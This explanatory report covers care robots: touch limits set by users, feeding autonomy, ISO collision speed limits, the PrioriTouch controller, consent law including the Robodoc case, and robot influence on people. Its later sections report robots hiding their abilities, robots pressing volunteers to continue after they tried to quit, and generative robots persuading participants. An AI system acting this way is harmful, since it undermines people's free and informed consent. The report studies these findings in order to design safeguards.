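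The rules varied sharply by body region. Seventeen of the 18 wanted the robot's arms to stay about an arm's length from the head and face. Thirteen would let them near the torso or waist, but only for brief, expected movements, and commonly no closer than a hand's width. Fifteen accepted the hands and forearms as the robot's workspace and didn't mind a quick brush there. Fourteen said contact with the elbow would make them flinch, though they didn't mind contact with the forearm right next to it. Thirteen were fairly relaxed about the neck. A designer relying on a general idea of which body parts are private would probably have gotten both the elbow and the neck wrong.

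Being in control made people more willing to let the arms come close. One volunteer would allow an arm near the face for a handover "because I'm expecting it and I can stop it." Moving slowly was not enough to reassure people, who disliked an arm that crept or hovered. They preferred one that paused at the edge of a sensitive area, moved in with an obvious purpose and left. Sixteen were happy for the robot's hand to act fairly freely, but twelve were wary of its elbow, which swings close to the ribs. The elbow of a washing arm does the same when the arm reaches across a bed.

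Trust was higher when people wrote the rules, with a median of 5.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.18 under the script. Perceived safety rose less, from 3.00 to 3.33. The volunteers rated the scripted arms as more intelligent. Zhou and colleagues found that sweat on the skin, which increases with arousal, differed between the conditions only while an arm was approaching, and not during handing over, holding or withdrawing. This suggests that a washing robot should give its warnings and ask its questions before it first touches each region of the body.

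The study has clear limits as a guide to washing. The volunteers were 28 on average and used to technology, and the arms handed them things rather than rubbing their skin. The comparison also does not separate how much autonomy the arms had from whose rules they followed. The script included deliberate jerks and delays, and the operator was told to ignore flinches. So the study is better evidence that people want to set rules for each region of the body than that autonomy itself bothers them.

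People who depend on help may also be less keen to approve every step. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues used a robotic arm at the University of Washington to feed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the piece of fruit, the angle at which the fork speared it, the angle at which the fork approached the mouth, and the moment of delivery. Three other versions each gave the robot one of the last three choices. The participants had already tried full autonomy, in which they chose only the food. Eight more people judged the versions from videos.

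Neither group showed a statistically significant preference among the levels of autonomy. The ten people who came to the laboratory found low autonomy more work than full autonomy, but handing a single choice to the robot did not make the task noticeably easier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy is not always better. That conclusion is fair, but a study this small could easily miss a real preference, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent.

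The participants' comments are more informative than the averages. One man, paralyzed from the top of the neck down, wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except the speed. Another preferred the autonomous mode but wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed if something went wrong. A participant who had his own robotic arm with no autonomy said that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the average trial in the study.

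On average, participants would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. The researchers staged these errors, and the robot always recovered after one more try, so people may be less tolerant of real ones. No participants noticed when the robot waited an extra five seconds after they opened their mouths.

People may also judge a robot's errors more harshly than their own. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes earlier work with assistive arms in which users' satisfaction fell sharply when the robot made errors by itself, but hardly depended on performance when they steered it. They preferred manual control even though it took more effort. The sample was small, and the finding does not fit well with the case of the man who wanted to give one command.

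A robot can accommodate both kinds of user if its autonomy is adjustable. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a Washington feeding robot with this feature. By default it waits for a go-ahead between steps, but the user can let it continue by itself. The user can also pause it at any time, choose from a list of next steps or steer the arm directly. Six people each ate a meal with it in a cafeteria, office or conference room, and one of them then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

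At home, lighting and reflections interfered with the software that located the man's face. He didn't want the fork "nearing my eyes" under its guidance, so he steered the arm to his mouth himself. This took many commands until he worked out a resting position from which turning one joint would bring the fork to his mouth. After that he needed only one button. But when the researchers offered to let him adjust the robot's map of obstacles around him, he told them, "Totally automate that."

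The assignments for washing should likewise be defaults that the man can change for each region of his body, including during the wash. Making them adjustable is also more practical than looking for one level of autonomy that suits everyone, since the studies give little reason to think such a level exists.

### A speed limit for a moving arm

Even a robot with very little discretion can hit someone by accident. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, addressed this in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It treats the body part as a mass on a spring and calculates how fast the robot can be moving, relative to the person, without the collision exceeding a permitted force:

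v = F / √(mk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed, F is the permitted force on that body part, and k is the part's stiffness. The *reduced mass*, m, combines the mass of the robot with the mass of the body part:

m = 1 / (1/robot mass + 1/body mass)

The formula follows from conservation of energy. The collision's kinetic energy, ½mv², goes into compressing a spring, which stores F²/2k when squeezed with force F. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the speed limit.

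*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as a force of 140 newtons (N), a stiffness of 25 N per millimeter and a mass of 40 kg. Suppose the robot's mass is 10 kg. Then:

- The reduced mass is 1 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 8 kg.
- The stiffness is 25,000 N per meter, so mk is 200,000 and its square root is about 447.
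- The speed limit is 140 / 447, or about 0.31 meters per second.

That is roughly a foot per second. At the permitted force, the chest would give way by 140/25, or 5.6 millimeters.

The abdomen has a lower permitted force, 110 N, but the same calculation gives it a higher speed limit, about 0.39 meters per second. Its stiffness is only 10 N per millimeter, so it absorbs the energy over a longer distance. A lighter robot can also be allowed to move faster. Reducing the robot's mass from 10 kg to 5 kg raises the chest limit to about 0.42 meters per second.

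*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the robot mass in the formula as half the mass of the moving parts plus whatever the robot is carrying, so 10 kg corresponds to an empty-handed arm with 20 kg of moving parts. The specification permits more force in a brief knock than when the robot traps someone. On the back of the hand, the limit is 280 N for the first half second and 140 N after that. If the force limit for a brief knock to the chest were also doubled, the speed limit would double to about 0.63 meters per second, so 0.31 is the cautious figure.

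Many engineers find the formula too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting limit "severely conservative." One reason is that the formula assumes the robot and the body part stick together after impact. Another is that it uses one fixed mass for the robot, when the mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compared the two masses and found that the fixed one generally gives lower speed limits. These are good arguments for letting a factory arm move faster, but they matter little for washing, where speed is rarely the main danger.

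### Why collision limits do not settle washing

The collision formula applies to accidental blows. A washing robot touches the man on purpose, for perhaps twenty minutes, while hardly moving toward him. It could stay well under 0.31 meters per second and still lean on his chest with 100 N, about the weight of a 10 kg suitcase. That force is below the formula's 140 N, but no nurse would press that hard while washing someone. By comparison, the feeding robot that Nanavati and colleagues built aborts its movement if it measures more than 1 N while approaching the face, and uses a limit of 4 N for most other movements.

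Washing also drags a cloth across the skin, which pulls the skin sideways. This sideways force, called *shear*, can tear thin skin at a pressure that would be harmless if the cloth stayed still. The collision formula has no term for shear. A newer ISO draft, *Safety of machinery*, sorts machine contact with people into five groups, one of which is sliding contact, defined by pressure and shear together. The draft is not yet final, and it covers machinery in general rather than care.

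The people tested to set force limits for robots differ from the people who need washing. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested over 100 people by striking them with a pendulum and pressing on them with an algometer, an instrument that applies a measured force to the skin. It used the results to calculate pressure and force limits for the 29 body parts in ISO/TS 15066. Volunteers for such tests have to be fit enough to be struck and pinched safely. A man who cannot wash alone may have very thin skin or brittle ribs, or take a drug that makes him bruise. If he has no feeling in his legs, a limit based on when pressure starts to hurt does not protect them.

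ISO's own standards have the same boundary. In February 2025 it published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2 now contains most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, but the contact limits are in an annex marked "informative," so they are guidance rather than requirements. The series covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and where the people near the robot are working adults (ISO, 2025). Part 1 also excludes handling, lifting and transporting people. A washing robot in a care home is therefore outside the standard because of both its task and its setting.

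ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, comes closer because it addresses physical contact between robots and the people they serve. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO registered the final draft of a replacement for approval in July 2025 but had not published it as of June 2026. ISO states that the new edition is not intended for medical applications. Buyers need to ask whether a washing robot is sold as a household aid or for treating patients, because the new edition might apply to the first but not the second.

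A maker could truthfully advertise that a washing robot meets the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but those limits are for collisions with factory workers and don't show that the robot can wash someone safely. The collision limit is still useful for capping how fast the arms approach. The maker needs separate and much lower limits for pressure, shear and how long the robot rubs one spot, and has to support them with tests on skin like the user's.

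### PrioriTouch and the ranking of contacts

A robot arm washing someone often presses on them in several places at once. To reach the man's far shoulder, it may have to rest across his belly, and easing off the belly may push it harder into his ribs. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for handling such conflicts. The Cornell group that built RABBIT developed it with the Toyota Research Institute.

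PrioriTouch gives the robot the goal of following its wiping path and, for each body part it touches, the goal of keeping the force there below the person's comfort threshold. The controller puts these goals in a strict order, and the robot's discretion consists of choosing that order. The first goal gets whatever movement it needs, and each later goal can use only the freedom of movement that is left. If the belly comes first and the wiping path last, the arm will leave a patch dirty rather than press too hard on the belly.

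Before it has met a particular user, the robot estimates the thresholds with a formula:

comfort threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The pain limits come from earlier research on how much force hurts each body part. The sensitivity ratio comes from a survey of 98 adults aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Respondents looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped helper robot and marked where on a map of 37 body regions they would be comfortable with its touch. The ratio for a region is the number of times people chose it divided by the number of times they chose the most popular region. If people chose a region half as often as the most popular one, the robot starts at 35% of the pain limit. Respondents chose arms and hands most often, and hardly anyone chose the buttocks or genitals.

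This formula converts reluctance into a lower force limit, which is a mistake for some regions. Someone who doesn't mark the groin probably doesn't want the robot to touch it at all, even lightly. PrioriTouch is suited to deciding how hard to press, and should run only on regions the man has already agreed to. It also starts from pain limits, which work poorly for skin that tears before it hurts.

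The robot then learns from complaints. If the user says "my stomach hurts a bit," the software records a request for a small decrease on the abdomen. The robot changes the threshold, moves its arm to a safe position and tries out different orderings on a simulated copy of itself and the user. It uses a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns which choice brings the most reward in a given situation. The algorithm fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it scores every remaining candidate by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the expected reward, then picks the one with the highest score. The bonus makes it try choices it knows little about. The reward rises when an ordering gives priority to the body part the user complained about, and falls when the force on any part exceeds its threshold.

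The robot tries different orderings in simulation, so the user doesn't have to feel the bad ones. The user does have to wait, for 52 seconds on average, though the wait fell to about 30 seconds as the robot's estimates improved. That is tolerable in a laboratory but long for someone lying wet on a bed.

Madan and colleagues first simulated a bed bath in which the arm touched seven body regions. Across four wiping paths and three simulated users, PrioriTouch exceeded the comfort thresholds significantly less often than two simpler methods, one that kept a fixed order and one that reshuffled the order whenever the force exceeded a threshold.

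They then tried PrioriTouch and the reshuffling method on eight volunteers with no visible mobility limitations. The robot wiped ground coffee off their arms and legs while they lay still, and they rated it from 1 to 5:

| | Reshuffling method | PrioriTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| Safety | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Comfort | 4.65 | 4.82 |

Seven of the eight participants preferred PrioriTouch. But the safety and comfort ratings barely differed, and both methods scored so close to 5 that there was little room to improve. The largest gap was in how well the robot did the job, but PrioriTouch still got only a middling score on that. The simulation supports the claim that PrioriTouch stays within force limits better. The human trial shows that the system can work on real people, but not that a frail person would be safer or more comfortable with it.

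In a separate test, ten of 11 people preferred describing their discomfort in words to giving a number in newtons, and they found it significantly less demanding. Someone being washed can therefore say "a bit softer", and the robot calculates the change in force.

PrioriTouch has less discretion than the washing robot in the table. A person steered the arm remotely to create its wiping paths, so the robot chose neither where to wash nor in what order. Its learning also depends on someone noticing and reporting discomfort. A man with no feeling in his leg would never trigger a correction there, however hard the arm pressed. Users can also ask for more force, and he might do that because he feels nothing. The caregiver's ceiling on pressure should therefore be a fixed limit that the robot's learning cannot override.

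## What a person must be told before a robot acts on them

A limit on pressure protects a man's skin whether or not he knows about it. His consent is different, because it depends on what someone has told him about the robot and how much of that he has understood. Medical ethicists commonly list five conditions for valid consent:

- *Capacity*: the person is able to make the decision.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody forces them or puts undue pressure on them.
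- *Disclosure*: someone gives them the relevant information.
- *Understanding*: they take the information in.
- *Authorization*: they give permission, rather than merely failing to object.

The list overlaps with much of Singh's nine conditions, but it separates giving people information from making sure they understand it. A care home could give the man an accurate leaflet but not have his consent because the print is too small for him to read. He could also understand every word and reply, "I suppose you'll do it anyway," which is resignation rather than authorization. Even excellent disclosure doesn't secure his consent if dementia has taken away his capacity or he is afraid of upsetting the staff.

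### What doctors have to disclose

Courts have judged disclosure in two main ways. Some compare what the doctor said with what other responsible doctors would have said. Others consider what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know.

For decades, British courts relied on medical opinion to decide which risks a doctor should discuss with a patient. The House of Lords took this approach in *Sidaway* (1985), as the law firm Brodies' *Explaining the risks* describes. Some American courts had already moved away from it. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not mentioned a roughly 1% risk of paralysis from a back operation. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about treatment. American states still differ over which test they use.

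The UK Supreme Court adopted a patient-based test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A doctor had not told a pregnant woman about a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during the birth, and the complication happened. According to LAG's summary of the case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor did not mention the risk because most women who heard about it chose a cesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests.

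The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. Under the test quoted in *Change in Doctors' Information Obligations*, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The part about the particular patient matters a great deal for washing. A man who panics when something approaches from behind would want to know that one of the robot's arms comes from behind the shoulder, even if most people might not care, and a caregiver who knows this about him should tell him. Courts developed these tests for doctors and may not apply them in the same way to a care home, but the tests are still a sensible model for anyone who has to explain a robot.

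The doctor-based test works especially badly for new robots. When only a few clinics use a machine, the only doctors who have an established way of describing it to patients are those who chose to buy it.

### The Robodoc case

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2006), decided what a clinic should have told a patient about Robodoc, a converted industrial robot that milled a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant.

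*Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007), a history of the robot of that name, describes how it was used in hip surgery. Staff first put metal pins in the patient's thigh bone and took a CT scan. The surgeon chose an implant and planned its position on a computer, then opened the hip by hand. The robot used the pins to match the plan to the bone, then milled the bone for about 20 minutes while the surgeon watched a monitor and could interrupt. The robot had almost no discretion because it could not change the plan partway through.

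In September 1995, a surgeon used Robodoc on a woman in an operation that lasted five and a half hours. The implant fitted exactly, but the operation damaged a nerve, and afterward she had lasting problems with her leg and foot. She sued the clinic, its medical director and the surgeon, claiming that they had treated her negligently and had not told her enough. Two lower courts rejected her claim, and the Bundesgerichtshof ruled on her appeal on June 13, 2006.

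The court found no negligence in the treatment. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and its known or suspected drawbacks against standard treatment. An expert witness explained that fitting a new hip socket in a cramped space can overstretch the nerve, and that the surgeon can't always prevent this. Surgeons still fitted the socket by hand in Robodoc operations, so the robot may have had nothing to do with the injury. The length of the operation didn't prove a mistake either, because setting up the robot took time and the woman's anatomy required extra work.

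The court did fault the clinic for not warning her that the robotic operation could carry unknown risks. Staff had described the known advantages and disadvantages of both the manual and the robotic operation, and had said that the robotic one was new. With standard treatment, doctors don't need to add that unknown complications are always possible, since this would only confuse and worry people. But American doctors had first tried Robodoc on patients in 1992, and this clinic had used it only since 1994. The court held that doctors may use such a new method only after making it unmistakably clear that it could carry unknown risks, so that the patient can choose between an established operation with known risks and a new one whose dangers nobody fully understands yet.

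The patient still lost her case because the court held that she had accepted the risk of nerve damage, which was the injury she suffered. One doctor had explained in detail which nerves the operation could injure and how this might affect her legs, though that explanation was about the conventional operation. Another doctor had warned her about nerve damage again two days before surgery. The clinic's failure to mention other, unknown risks did not entitle her to damages because those risks never harmed her.

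The woman also argued that the clinic should have told her that a longer operation made nerve damage more likely. The court did not settle this point. It noted that no representative studies comparing the methods existed in 1995, and that a study finding more nerve damage with Robodoc dated from 2003. Doctors generally have to tell patients about serious scientific warnings. With a new method, they may also have to tell them about sufficiently well-founded suspicions, but not mere conjecture.

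The ruling defines a risk by the type of injury and gives little weight to how likely it is. But someone might accept a 1% chance of nerve damage and refuse a 5% chance. If the robot did make nerve damage more likely, the woman had accepted a smaller risk than the one she faced. The ruling may be fair to a clinic that had no reliable figures in 1995, but it is a poor model for obtaining consent. When figures exist, patients need to know how often each complication happens with and without the robot.

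### What the clinics' patients were not told

About 10,000 people in Germany had Robodoc operations between 1994 and 2004. Caetano da Rosa reports that the FDA had not cleared the robot, because American law required extensive human studies that nobody had done. German law did not require clinical trials before hospitals could use it. One Frankfurt clinic performed 4,931 of the operations and assured patients on its website that there were no robot-specific complications.

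In October 2003, German health insurers asked their medical advisory body, MDS, to assess Robodoc. MDS's *Tätigkeitsbericht*, its activity report for 2003 and 2004, says MDS found only two randomized trials. In the better one, Robodoc patients had more complications, longer operations and greater blood loss, with no difference in how well their hips worked after two years. In the weaker one, complication rates and results after one year were similar. No long-term results existed. MDS found a tendency toward more complications with Robodoc, although the studies varied widely. It concluded that nobody had proved Robodoc superior to milling by hand, and that the method was still at the clinical testing stage.

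The better trial was evidently the one by Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), which randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery. According to Ace Report's *Robotic-assisted hip arthroplasty no better than manual implantation*, patients in the robotic group had more equal leg lengths and better-aligned implants right after surgery. But 18% of the attempted robotic operations failed, and surgeons had to finish them by hand.

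*Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc® für die Begutachtungspraxis* (2005) compared the assessment with 44 malpractice complaints. These involved the whole range of ordinary hip-replacement complications and none specific to robots. The Frankfurt clinic's statement may have been literally true but misleading, because a robot can be more dangerous by causing the usual injuries more often, without causing any new kind.

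Robots newer than Robodoc may do better. HealthDay (2022) reported on 2,247 hip replacements at one American hospital, where 0.6% of the robot-assisted hips dislocated, compared with 2.5% of the others. The patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. The evidence a patient hears has to be about the robot that will operate on them, so a hospital that quoted Robodoc's results to a patient about to have surgery with a newer machine would also be misinforming them.

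### What patients say they want to know

If doctors have to disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant, it makes sense to ask patients what that is. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 adults who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The video interviews typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included 32 open and seven closed questions. Interviewers avoided the term "AI" so that people would think about the robot itself.

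Of the participants, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous robotic surgery. That share fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract), and to only 14% if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled.

The participants also chose from a list of things they would need to know before deciding:

| Information | Share who needed it |
|---|---|
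| How the team will use the robot | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that semi-autonomous robots work | 78% |
| Whether the robot will train on patients' data | 76% |
| How much autonomy the robot will have | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a robot failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to using the robot | 74% |
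| Limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| Payments to the robot's maker | 22% |

More of them needed to know how the team would use the robot than how much autonomy it would have. This is another reason to give patients a list of the choices the robot will make, rather than just its level of autonomy.

Wu and colleagues grouped the participants' comments into four themes. People saw informed consent as part of their right to decide what happens to their bodies. They worried about new risks, such as glitches, power cuts and hacking. Their trust in the surgeon strongly affected whether they would accept the robot, and all expected the surgeon to be physically present. They also saw benefits, including steadier movements and less tired surgeons. Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose involvement a surgeon should also disclose. People did not want to be among the robot's first patients.

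The percentages may be too high, because it is easy to say that you need more information. But participants did not simply agree to everything, since the figure for payments was low. The sample is a bigger problem. The researchers approached 572 people to get 50 interviews, and those who took part may be unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also began by describing the robots' benefits, so participants who praised the robots may sometimes have been repeating what they had just heard.

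### What to disclose about a robot with discretion

Surgeons' organizations have started to give similar advice. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) is a white paper written for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. The paper recommends that surgeons tell patients what the AI does, how they divide the work with it, and how they can check or override it. Surgeons should also tell patients about their own training with the system, the risks of bias, malfunction and data leaks, and how the patient's care would differ without AI.

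Patients' expectations may also need correcting. Hashimoto and colleagues note that media and science fiction lead some people to expect error-free surgery and others to fear the machine. They add that a surgeon may be unable to explain why an opaque system made a recommendation, and that a patient harmed as a result could challenge the consent in court.

*The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers clearly label AI tools as experimental, developmental or validated, and that colorectal surgeons in Britain and Ireland tell patients which label applies. It also says surgeons can't delegate their legal and ethical duties around informed consent to AI. Similarly, a washing robot can ask "Shall I do your back now?", but a person should explain the robot before it first touches anyone.

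A robot may also fail partway through a procedure. Contaldo, Triggiani and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Implication in Utilizing Automated Robots*, propose a consent form for robotic procedures in interventional radiology, where doctors use medical images to guide instruments through the body. They argue that patients should be told about any possible switch to another technique, however unlikely, and explicitly accept or refuse it, rather than give a general consent to "robotic treatment." If a patient refuses, the doctor may decline to start.

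Some men will choose a washing robot so that no other person sees or touches them. If the robot breaks down halfway, someone will have to rinse off the soap, so the man should decide beforehand who may do it.

For a robot with discretion, the caregiver should cover at least these points:

- What the robot chooses, what it leaves to the person, and the limits it cannot exceed.
- Who is watching, whether they are also watching anyone else, and how they can stop the robot. Patients using the blood-drawing robot Aletta, for example, may be sharing a supervisor.
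- How many similar people the robot has worked on, what went wrong and how often, and how that compares with care by hand. This includes gaps in the evidence and the possibility of unknown risks.
- How to withdraw consent, and what the robot will do next. It should make a *safe retreat*, the movement that ends contact with the least harm. If it is holding up a leg, letting go at once could hurt more than lowering it.
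- What a human could do instead, and when. A human alternative that is only available next Thursday is not much of an alternative for someone who needs a wash now.

### Data and touch need separate permission

In *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024), the legal scholar Mona Naomi Lintvedt criticizes robotics research for using the word "consent" loosely. Discussions of consent to robots tend to focus on *informational privacy*, or the privacy of personal data, but robots have bodies, so they also interfere with *physical privacy*.

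The washing robot records images of a naked man and touches him. He might be glad to have his back washed but refuse to let the manufacturer keep the pictures or train software on them. Neither agreeing to a wash nor accepting a privacy policy gives permission for both the touching and the use of his images. Kinross and colleagues recommend separate layers of consent for treatment, for using and sharing data, and for developing AI tools.

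Some of these permissions are hard to separate in practice. The robot needs a camera to wash the man, so he can't accept the wash and refuse all use of images. But the robot doesn't need to store the images afterward, and the care home shouldn't make the wash conditional on him letting the manufacturer keep them.

The man can end the touching within seconds, but if he withdraws consent to the use of his images after the manufacturer has trained a model on them, it may be unable to remove their influence. He needs to know this before the first wash.

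### Can anyone consent to acts that nobody can predict?

Lintvedt argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard, if not impossible, to obtain. People would have to understand the robot's intentions and capabilities, which are complex. They can say yes or no, but often can't give informed and free consent. This is a greater concern with a learned policy, because even its engineers can't predict which strokes the robot will make.

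Patients already consent to acts they can't predict. Someone who has a tumor removed doesn't approve each cut, and the surgeon may have to change course if the tumor has stuck to a nearby organ. The patient has agreed to a purpose and a range of acts, and relies on the surgeon's judgment within that range. The consent form that Contaldo and colleagues propose works the same way: patients accept or refuse the foreseeable changes of technique, and the doctor judges during the procedure whether one is necessary.

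The comparison with surgeons is a good one, but it leaves out how much patients already know about them. Patients can assume, without being told, that a surgeon won't mistake a fold in the sheet for a leg. Human mistakes are fairly familiar, while Hashimoto and colleagues warn that AI systems may make mistakes with high confidence and in less predictable ways. Patients also pick surgeons for their judgment. One 38-year-old man told Wu and colleagues that some people want a particular surgeon because of the choices that surgeon makes, so they should know if a person is no longer making a choice. A patient who is told that a surgeon will use her judgment learns quite a lot, but learns almost nothing if told the same about a robot.

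A robot therefore needs explicit limits that its learned policy cannot override. Besides the caregiver's ceiling on pressure, these could include a list of body regions it must not touch and a ban on gripping a wrist that pulls away. The man then needs to know the worst that the limits allow and be willing to accept it, but he doesn't need to predict the strokes.

This answers much of Lintvedt's objection. People take pills without understanding the chemistry, and the man needs to understand only what the robot might do to him, not how its software works. But the objection holds when the manufacturer can't describe the range of things the robot might do. If nobody knows whether the robot might pin down his arm, nobody can tell him, and he hasn't consented to it.

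Even a well-defined range can contain harms nobody has thought of. A soft cloth at a safe pressure might still irritate the skin after a month of identical strokes. The Bundesgerichtshof's rule handles such cases reasonably, because a person who knows that a robot may have unknown risks can decide whether to accept that uncertainty. The warning shouldn't excuse a manufacturer that could have found the problem with ordinary testing.

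### A sample disclosure for the washing robot

Before the first wash, a caregiver could say something like this to a man who can speak and decide for himself. The test results are invented.

> This robot can wash you, if you'd like. One arm holds a warm cloth, and the other can steady your arm or leg. You choose which parts it washes, and it chooses the order, the strokes and how hard to press, up to the limit I've set for your skin. It won't touch your chest, groin or bottom unless you say yes to each of them separately. It isn't allowed to hold you down. I'll stay in the room with a stop button, and you can also stop it by saying "stop." You don't have to give a reason. It should notice if you pull away, but it sometimes misses that. If it's holding your leg when it stops, it will lower your leg before moving back. If you stop halfway, or it breaks down, I can finish by hand. Is that all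 right, or would you want someone else? It has washed 60 people so far. Three had sore skin afterward, and we don't know if that's more than with washing by hand. None of the 60 had skin as thin as yours. The robot is new, so it could cause problems that nobody has seen yet. It needs its cameras to see where you are, and it deletes the pictures after the wash unless you agree to let the company keep them. I'll ask you about that another time, and you can say no and still use the robot. I can also wash you by hand now, and it won't take any longer. Would you like the robot, or me, or no wash at the moment?

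The caregiver should then ask him to explain in his own words what the robot will choose and how he can stop it. If he says it will check with him before every stroke, he has misunderstood, and she needs to explain again before the robot touches him.

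## People who are dependent, easily influenced or unable to consent

A man may be able to explain exactly what a washing robot will do and still have agreed to it only because the robot coaxed him or because nobody else would wash him. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to give valid consent.

### Why knowing about the robot is not enough

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that explaining a lifelike robot to people does not stop it from influencing them. Even babies treat faces and lifelike movement as signs of a social being, and adults see intentions in a moving stick. A robot that smiles or holds someone's gaze triggers the same reactions, though it feels no friendliness and is only tracking a face. People don't have to believe the robot is alive to react this way. They grow attached to film characters they know are fictional, and may likewise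 feel rude refusing a robot they know is a machine.

A robot's appearance can hide what it is able to do. It could close its eyes, as if to give a man privacy while he undresses, but keep watching him through another camera. Berzuk and colleagues draw on John Danaher's account of robot deception, which treats hiding an ability as worse than faking one because people let their guard down. They conclude that even a well-informed "yes" isn't consent if the decision wasn't really the person's own.

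In an experiment at their university in Manitoba, researchers asked volunteers to rename computer files for 80 minutes and told them three times that they were free to leave. Half the volunteers worked under an actor in a lab coat, and half under a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice. When a volunteer tried to quit, the actor or robot answered, "Please continue. We need more data." If the volunteer insisted, the demands grew firmer, up to "The experiment requires that you continue." The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), which two of the researchers wrote, reports that 86% obeyed the actor to the end and 46% the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and some carried on although they thought it might be broken. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that a person in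 the next room was secretly controlling the robot.

The experiment shows that people may obey a robot even after someone has told them they needn't, but it is weaker evidence that lifelike design is the cause. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared robots with different bodies and found no effect of the body or of how autonomous the robot seemed. They suggest that the robot's apparent authority may matter more. If so, a plain mechanical arm could put as much pressure on the man as a robot with a friendly face, as long as he thinks the care home has put it in charge.

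Berzuk and colleagues also cite an experiment with a staged fire. A robot guided 26 volunteers through a building, and half of them saw it do this badly. Minutes later, with smoke in the air and an alarm sounding, all 26 followed it. In further trials, some people followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, such as that the volunteers sensed no real danger or were being polite. If they were being polite, the result is less worrying for fire safety but still a problem for consent, because a man who lets a robot wash him only to be polite may not want to be washed.

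Neither experiment involved intimate touch, which people may refuse more readily than a dull task. But a care robot that washes the same man every morning can learn far more about him than these robots could learn about their participants. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a small study of robots that use generative AI, participants went along with 22 of 36 attempts to persuade them. All of them thought the robot would be more persuasive if it knew more about them personally.

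### Human caregivers also influence people

A nurse who says "Let's get you nice and clean" while pulling back the blanket makes it hard to refuse. In the Manitoba experiment, a human actor got nearly twice as many people to obey as a robot did, so replacing the nurse with a robot might reduce the pressure on the patient. A rule that consent must be free of all influence would also invalidate consent to most care given by humans.

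But the man can also influence the nurse, who may notice his embarrassment and feel ashamed of hurrying him. A robot feels no shame, and it can adjust its approach to tiny changes in his face without him realizing. Its manufacturer can also install the same persuasive script in thousands of machines. These differences worsen the problem Kumar raised, that a more powerful party can shape the answer it receives.

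On the other hand, a robot's influence is easier to control than a nurse's, because a manufacturer can build a robot that never sighs when a resident refuses, while a manager can't stop every nurse from doing so.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* proposes two design goals: narrowing the gap between what a robot can do and what people think it can do, and preserving people's ability to decide for themselves. It accepts that every social robot will mislead people to some extent, and recommends keeping this away from anything that matters to their consent. For the washing robot, these goals could lead to the following rules:

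- The robot has no face, and never acts hurt or affectionate. It can wash someone without either.
- A light next to each camera shows when that camera is on.
- It asks once, in neutral words. After a "no", it doesn't ask again unless the man brings the subject up.
- A caregiver asks for his initial consent while the robot is out of the room. If he says "no" to her and "yes" to the robot, she goes by the "no."

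A warning label would not be enough. Berzuk and colleagues compare robot companies to businesses that serve alcohol, which have a legal duty to protect their customers even though the customers choose to drink.

### When refusing means going unwashed

If a care home offers its residents only a robot wash or no wash, they can't refuse for long because they need to be washed. So their consent is weak even if nobody pressures them.

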